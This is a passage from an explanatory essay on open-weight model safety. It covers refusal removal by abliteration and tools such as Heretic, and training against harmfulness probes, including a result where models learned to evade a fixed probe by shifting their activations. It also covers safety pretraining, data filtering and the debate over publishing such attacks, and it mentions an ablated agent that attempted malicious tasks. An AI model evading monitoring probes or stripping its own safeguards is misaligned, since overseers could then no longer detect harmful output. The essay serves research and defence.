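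In tests by Muhamed and colleagues and by Brugere and colleagues, how well the safeguard resisted abliteration depended heavily on its settings and on the attacker's persistence. A developer would need to tune it for each model and still could not rely on it once the weights were public.

### Training a model against a probe

Operators can use a probe to detect harmful answers, and developers can use one during training to discourage them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, starts with two models that comply with harmful requests: an abliterated Llama 3 8B and an early Mistral 7B that never had much safety training.

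At each training step, the model writes its own answers to harmful and harmless prompts. A probe reads the activations for every token of the answers and gives each token a score *z*, which is above zero if the text looks harmful. The training then minimises the average of

loss per token = max(0, 1 + *z*)

A token that scores 0.5 adds 1.5 to the total, and one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6. Once a score falls below −1, the token adds nothing, so the training stops acting on it. A second term keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were before the training.

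When the researchers left the probe unchanged throughout training, the model learned to evade it. The loss fell to zero, but the answers stayed harmful, with StrongREJECT scores above 0.40. Suppose the probe flags answers above 1 on some scale, with harmful answers at 3 and harmless ones at −1. If training moves both down by 4, harmful answers end up at −1 and harmless ones at −5. They are as far apart as before, but the probe no longer flags the harmful ones. The model's actual activations shifted in much this way.

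The researchers therefore updated the probe after every step. In the example, the new cut-off would be −3, and the probe would flag the harmful answers again. Shifting all the activations no longer evades the probe, so the model has to change what it writes. The researchers used 16 probes and flagged a token if any one of them did. The harm score of the abliterated Llama fell from 0.76 to 0.05, while its scores on standard ability tests stayed within 5% of the original's on average.

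### Why abliteration had little effect

The researchers then ran Heretic on the trained models to see whether abliteration would undo the training. On the ordinary Llama 3 8B, Heretic raised the harm score from 0.09 to 0.76. The table shows the results for models trained with probes. For the last two columns, the researchers discarded the probes after each step and trained new ones from scratch.

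| Model | Updated probes, before Heretic | Updated probes, after Heretic | New probes, before Heretic | New probes, after Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, one probe | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 8B, 16 probes | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B, one probe | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, 16 probes | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

With updated probes, the scores changed by −0.03 to +0.07. With new probes, three of the four scores rose by 0.18 to 0.22, so the resistance depends on whether the probes are updated or new, a training detail that has no obvious reason to matter. Each score is an average over only 40 requests.

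The models' unusual answers may explain much of the resistance. The training penalises harmful text but doesn't specify what the model should write instead. At most 1% of the answers from models trained with updated probes were explicit refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model defined a "bomb" as an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many were broken text, such as a long list of numbers with nothing beside them.

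Heretic searches for the edit that leaves the fewest refusal phrases, but these models produced hardly any before editing. Almost every candidate edit would have looked successful, so the search had little to guide it towards one that brought back harmful answers. A search guided by the harmfulness of the answers would be a stronger test.

The researchers also tested GCG and prefilling, which had little success against the models trained with 16 updated probes. But they don't claim that the method is secure, and they warn that none of these attacks was adapted to it, unlike the attacks Bailey and colleagues used to get past similar defences.

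Fine-tuning easily removed the protection. Training on 400 harmless conversations raised the harm score of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The ordinary Llama 3 8B scored only 0.12 after the same training. A company that adapted such a protected model for customer service could therefore make it dangerous by accident. The researchers suggest that further training may overwrite the small change their method makes to an abliterated model, but they haven't tested this. When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model scored at least 0.66 after training.

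Training against a probe doesn't seem to have taught the models to hide harmful content from later detectors. On the two trained Llama models, a new linear probe scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one 87% and 90% of the time, compared with 89% before training. An operator could therefore train a hosted model this way and still monitor it.

Of the methods in this section, probe-guided training depends most on findings about model internals. It works only if the activations contain information about whether an answer is harmful, and updating the probe helps only because that information remains when the activations shift. But the method doesn't need a refusal direction, and it learns what counts as harmful from 1,500 labelled answers.

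### Building safety into pretraining

All of these methods alter a model that has already learned from harmful text. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues proposed starting earlier, with the pretraining data. Their approach removes unsafe text, rewrites some of it as educational or cautionary material, labels harmful passages with tags, and adds conversations that contain refusals. They released versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with different combinations of these steps.

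*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these versions before and after abliteration, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The version that combined every step kept nearly all its refusals. Versions with rewritten data plus either tags or refusal conversations also lost fairly few. The version with only filtered data lost many of its refusals, as did the one with filtered and rewritten data but no tags or refusal conversations.

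Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of training data spreads safety over more of the model's activations and makes it harder to remove. They didn't measure how widely the refusal signal was spread, so the claim about spreading is an interpretation of the refusal counts. They also conclude that refusal training alone is especially fragile, but none of the six versions used refusal conversations without the other steps.

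The attack may have been weak. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted each group's own average from its activations before finding the direction in which the activations varied most. This removes the difference between the groups' averages, which most versions of abliteration rely on. For example, if the harmful activations are (5, 2) and (5, 4) and the harmless ones are (1, 2) and (1, 4), the groups differ only along the first axis. After the subtraction, both groups become (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the direction of greatest variation is the second axis, which has nothing to do with harm.

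The edit reduced refusals in several models but had no effect on Qwen3 14B, whose refusals Russinovich removed by ablation. The combined version might do worse against a stronger attack such as Heretic, and a result on a model this small may not hold for larger ones.

The study also counted refusals, not harmful answers. This is a poor way to judge a version trained on filtered data, because a model that was never trained on text about a dangerous subject may give little information about it even when it stops refusing.

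### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text that could help someone create a biological threat. When they tested the models' knowledge directly, these models did much worse than ordinary ones on questions about such threats, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities.

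Abliteration can't supply the material filtered out of a model's training data, so an attacker has to teach it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the models still showed substantial resistance. They report more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards added after pretraining. By comparison, Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks on TAR typically took 500 steps.

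Filtering requires no understanding of how a model refuses or represents harm. The developer needs a way to recognise dangerous text and enough computing power to pretrain a model. It is therefore the clearest case of defenders of open-weight models gaining a good deal without research on refusal. It also suggests why later safeguards struggle. RMU and similar methods try to suppress knowledge already spread through the weights, and fine-tuning can restore it with far less text than teaching the subject from nothing would take.

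O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in documents from a search tool. An attacker who has the right documents could therefore use abliteration to stop a filtered model from refusing to explain them. The attacker would still have to find those documents, which is harder than asking a model that was trained on them.

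Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Knowledge of how to produce a pathogen is specialised, and most users will never miss it. Fraud and harassment mainly require ordinary writing skill, which no developer could filter out. Cybersecurity is in between, since models learn to attack software from the same text that teaches them to repair it. Because filtering has to happen before pretraining, it can't make models already in circulation safer. If a filtered model lacks the knowledge an attacker needs, the attacker can switch to an unfiltered one of similar ability, provided another developer has released it.

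## Whether findings about refusal should be published

Heretic and ReFAT both build on the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. The group could have kept its method private, published it without code, or delayed publication. Researchers face the same choice with every new attack and altered model, and they have made different decisions.

### Who moves last

The case for restraint in publishing rests largely on the order in which the two sides act, which Brugere and colleagues describe in their work on INSEP. The developer trains the defence once, before release, without seeing the attacker's prompts. The attacker then has the weights and unlimited computing time, and can choose where and how strongly to edit the model.

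Research published after a model's release helps attackers more than defenders, because a new attack works on every vulnerable model that people have already downloaded, while a new defence protects only models released later. When Weidmann added ARA to Heretic, for example, people could use it on models that were already years old.

An attacker also needs only one method that works. To measure how much this matters, Brugere and colleagues scored each defence against the average attack and then against the attack that worked best on it. Composite scores fell by 36% on average, while INSEP's fell by 7%.

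Some people conclude that researchers should not publish attacks. In May 2024, about two weeks after Arditi and colleagues previewed their results, Simon Lermen posted *Applying refusal-vector ablation to a Llama 3 70B agent*. Lermen, who had helped fine-tune refusal out of Llama 2 the year before, used ablation to build an agent, a model that plans and uses tools such as email. The agent attempted malicious tasks. A commenter on the post compared such work to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. The commenter thought researchers should not publish such work until defenders can cope with what others will build from it.

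For open-weight models already in circulation, that time may never come, because nobody can repair the downloaded copies. The rule would then keep their weaknesses secret permanently. Even a short delay is harder to justify for these models. People who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the company first and wait for a fix. This can work for a hosted model, and OpenAI added some filtering after Zhan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning removed GPT-4's refusals. But the developer of an open-weight model can use the warning only to protect its next release.

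### Why Arditi and colleagues published

Arditi and colleagues released their code. They argued that the method did not substantially change the risks of open-weight models, mainly because fine-tuning could already remove refusal cheaply and the developers of all the chat models they studied had also released the base models, which had no safety training. They hoped that evidence of fragile safeguards would lead to better ones and inform decisions about whether to release more powerful models.

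The first reason is sound as far as cost is concerned, since fine-tuning a large model took only a few dollars. It is weaker on effort because ablation, unlike fine-tuning, needs no example answers. Lermen, who had used both methods, wrote that collecting such answers had been the most laborious part of his earlier work.

The second reason is less convincing. When a commenter made the same point about Llama 3.1, Lermen replied that base models are erratic, need careful prompting and aren't trained to use tools. An attacker who wants an assistant that follows instructions would much prefer a chat model with its refusals removed.

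Both reasons are based only on how the method compared with what an attacker could already do in 2024, not on what other people might build from it. Heretic, a tool built on the method, later let people with no knowledge of model internals remove refusal. Such a tool was hard to foresee, and without the paper someone might have automated fine-tuning instead.

The hope for better safeguards has partly come true. INSEP, ReFAT and decoy directions were all developed in response to directional ablation, although none was designed to withstand fine-tuning. Any effect on release decisions is harder to see, since companies have continued to publish the weights of more capable models, including gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3.

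Arditi and colleagues could not easily have published the finding without also publishing the attack. Their main evidence that the direction controls refusal is that removing it makes models stop refusing, so a reader who understands the evidence also knows how to carry out the attack. Leaving out the code would have slowed down only people who couldn't write their own.

### What later researchers released

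Young made 46 edited models for the 2026 comparison of refusal-removal methods and released 36 of them without restriction. One reason was to let others check the results on the same weights. Saved settings are not enough for this, because when Young rebuilt four of the ARA models on a different GPU, the number of refusals on 100 test prompts changed by 5 to 9. The other reason was that people who design defences and detectors need altered models for testing. Hurtado, for instance, tested the audit on public uncensored models.

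Young's argument about risk was that uncensored versions of nine of the ten original models were already public. Young did not claim that these were as effective as the newly released versions, and tested public versions of only five of the nine models. Still, four of the eight public versions tested refused less than Young's best version of the same model, so the release probably gave attackers little extra help with those models.

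The argument doesn't cover OLMo 2 32B, because Young found no uncensored version of it. Young put the five edited versions behind an access request that Hugging Face approves automatically. This records who downloads them but, as Young acknowledges, doesn't limit who can get them. The edited OLMo 2 32B, the release most likely to give attackers something new, therefore had almost no protection. This may have mattered little, since an uncensored version of the newer Olmo 3.1 32B was already public.

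Young withheld five edited versions of Gemma 2 27B because Google's policy for that model forbids attempts to get around its safety filters and may also forbid sharing the results. This legal reason is a poor guide to danger. Other people had already published abliterated copies of the same model, and the best of Young's four main versions still refused about a quarter of harmful prompts. Young could release a version of Gemma 4 31B that refused almost no harmful prompts, because that model has a more permissive licence.

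Brugere and colleagues were more cautious. They did not release the attacked models, the defended models or the harmful prompts they had generated by rewording existing ones. They quoted only one answer that complied with a harmful request, a shortened reply about stealing ornaments from a neighbour's lawn.

Their ethics statement doesn't explain why they kept the models private. Withholding the attacked models hardly affects other researchers, who can repeat the attacks because all of them were already public. But INSEP is harder to check without the defended models, because an outside group has to train its own copy. If that copy fails, nobody can be sure whether the method or the copy was at fault. Brugere and colleagues had this problem when they rebuilt ReFAT, while Muhamed and colleagues could test a published copy.

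Brugere and colleagues published which defences had failed. They accept that this could help an attacker choose a target, but argue that keeping the failures secret would leave people relying on defences that don't work. Their results support this, since every defence except INSEP scored worse than no defence on at least one of the eight models. An attacker can find out whether a particular model is vulnerable by running Heretic on it. Without the published comparison, a developer choosing between defences would have to train and attack several versions of a model, so defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

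### Whether protecting refusal makes models harder to study

In another comment on Lermen's post, a reader argued that if a single direction controls refusal, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) conflicts with protecting models from malicious users. The only fix the reader could think of was to train the model so that its refusal signal became muddled, but researchers would then lose one of the few things they understood about its internals.

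One reply suggested that developers should not release the weights of very powerful models. Users can't edit a hosted model, so its developer has no need to obscure the refusal signal. Another participant answered that open release is a problem only under some conditions, such as when attack is easier than defence or the models are hard to align.

A further reply pointed out that keeping weights private doesn't protect against the people who control them. A model used by an army should refuse to help commit war crimes even if a general or a president gives the order, but those leaders may control the weights and could remove refusal from a model that was never released.

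INSEP shows that the conflict is real, though milder than the commenter feared. It doesn't require changing pretraining, but it makes harmful and harmless activations overlap along the refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that it trains for activations that can change while behaviour stays the same, the property Bailey and colleagues used to evade detectors.

The overlap could also mislead an auditor. Hurtado's audit uses a small gap between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts as a sign that someone has removed refusal, so it might wrongly flag a model whose refusals are unusually hard to remove.

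Even after INSEP, Brugere and colleagues could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly along another direction. A developer can also keep the original model for its own research, so INSEP mainly hinders outside researchers and auditors, who have only the released version and may need new ways to interpret it.

### The wider debate about interpretability

Interpretability researchers were arguing about whether to publish their work before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction. They worried mainly that understanding AI better would speed up companies' work on capabilities more than anyone's work on safety. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, conclude that there is no general answer. They would decide case by case, mainly by weighing how much the work helps with alignment against how much it could advance capabilities.

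Part of the worry came from H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos), a language model design that some people saw as an advance made possible by interpretability. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* discusses whether interpretability did make it possible. A commenter there who had discussed this with Hobbhahn knew of no advance from interpretability that had lasted as models grew. The commenter still didn't think researchers should publish everything, because the few known cases provide little evidence and a single important advance could do a lot of harm.

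A commenter replying to Hobbhahn and Chan accepted holding work back when there is a specific reason to expect harm, as with nuclear fission and the bomb, but saw no need for special caution about interpretability in general. The refusal direction meets this condition, since the paper that described it also showed how to use it to get harmful answers. But the main argument for publishing was that attackers already have another way to get the same result, and the commenter's condition doesn't take that into account.

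Bereska and Gavves's 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, lists capability gains and dual use among the field's risks. Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey lists malicious use, false confidence based on partial understanding, failures in deployment, and effort diverted from other safety work. Of these risks, openness most directly reduces false confidence, because others can attack a defence only if they know about it.

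A compromise would be to share sensitive findings only among organisations that promise to use them responsibly. For findings about refusal, this could have excluded many of the people who later worked on defences and tests. A small network set up in 2024 might well have left out both the bank that produced INSEP and Young, who works in a university's information systems department.

### What withholding could have achieved

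The method was simple enough that keeping it secret would have worked only if nobody else tried it. An attacker has to average a model's activations on two sets of prompts and apply a projection, and both techniques were already standard. In a post, Lermen mentions an anonymous user who claimed to have implemented the method independently and had already uploaded an altered Llama 3. This shows how quickly people could use the idea once it was public, but not how soon they would have thought of it themselves.

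Earlier research suggests that a group other than Arditi's would probably have found a working way to bypass refusal by steering within months, although nobody can know this. In 2023 Zou and colleagues made Vicuna 13B refuse harmless prompts more often by adding a harmfulness direction to its activations. Andy Zou later said that a demonstration released with that work could already make a model comply by steering it the opposite way. Nina Panickssery, one of Arditi's co-authors, had also published an early form of steering that bypassed refusal but made the answers too incoherent to be useful.

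The likelihood of rediscovery is a weaker argument for publishing than it seems. If keeping a finding secret delays both sides by the same number of months,

net harm avoided = months of delay × (monthly harm from attackers' use − monthly harm prevented by defenders' use)

Suppose attackers' use of a finding would cause 5 units of harm a month and defenders' use would prevent 2. Withholding the finding would then avoid a net 3 units of harm a month until someone else rediscovered it, or 9 units if that took three months. If defenders' use would prevent more harm than attackers' use would cause, any delay makes things worse. Early rediscovery therefore makes the decision matter less, but doesn't change which choice is better. In practice, the harms and benefits vary from month to month, because attackers can use a new method at once while defenders need time to train and release a protected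 model.

Arditi's argument about fine-tuning is stronger because it concerns the harm itself. Attackers could already remove refusal cheaply, so a second method gained them little each month. A commenter told Lermen that even a day or two of delay would have been worthwhile. Lermen replied with the same kind of argument as Arditi's, that altered models were already available.

This reasoning wouldn't justify publishing every future attack. Fine-tuning is a slow way to restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. A quick way would give attackers something they don't already have, and the developer could not repair copies people had already downloaded. Researchers who found one would then have good reason to warn developers privately before their next releases, and to withhold the code and altered models even if they published that the safeguard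 had failed.
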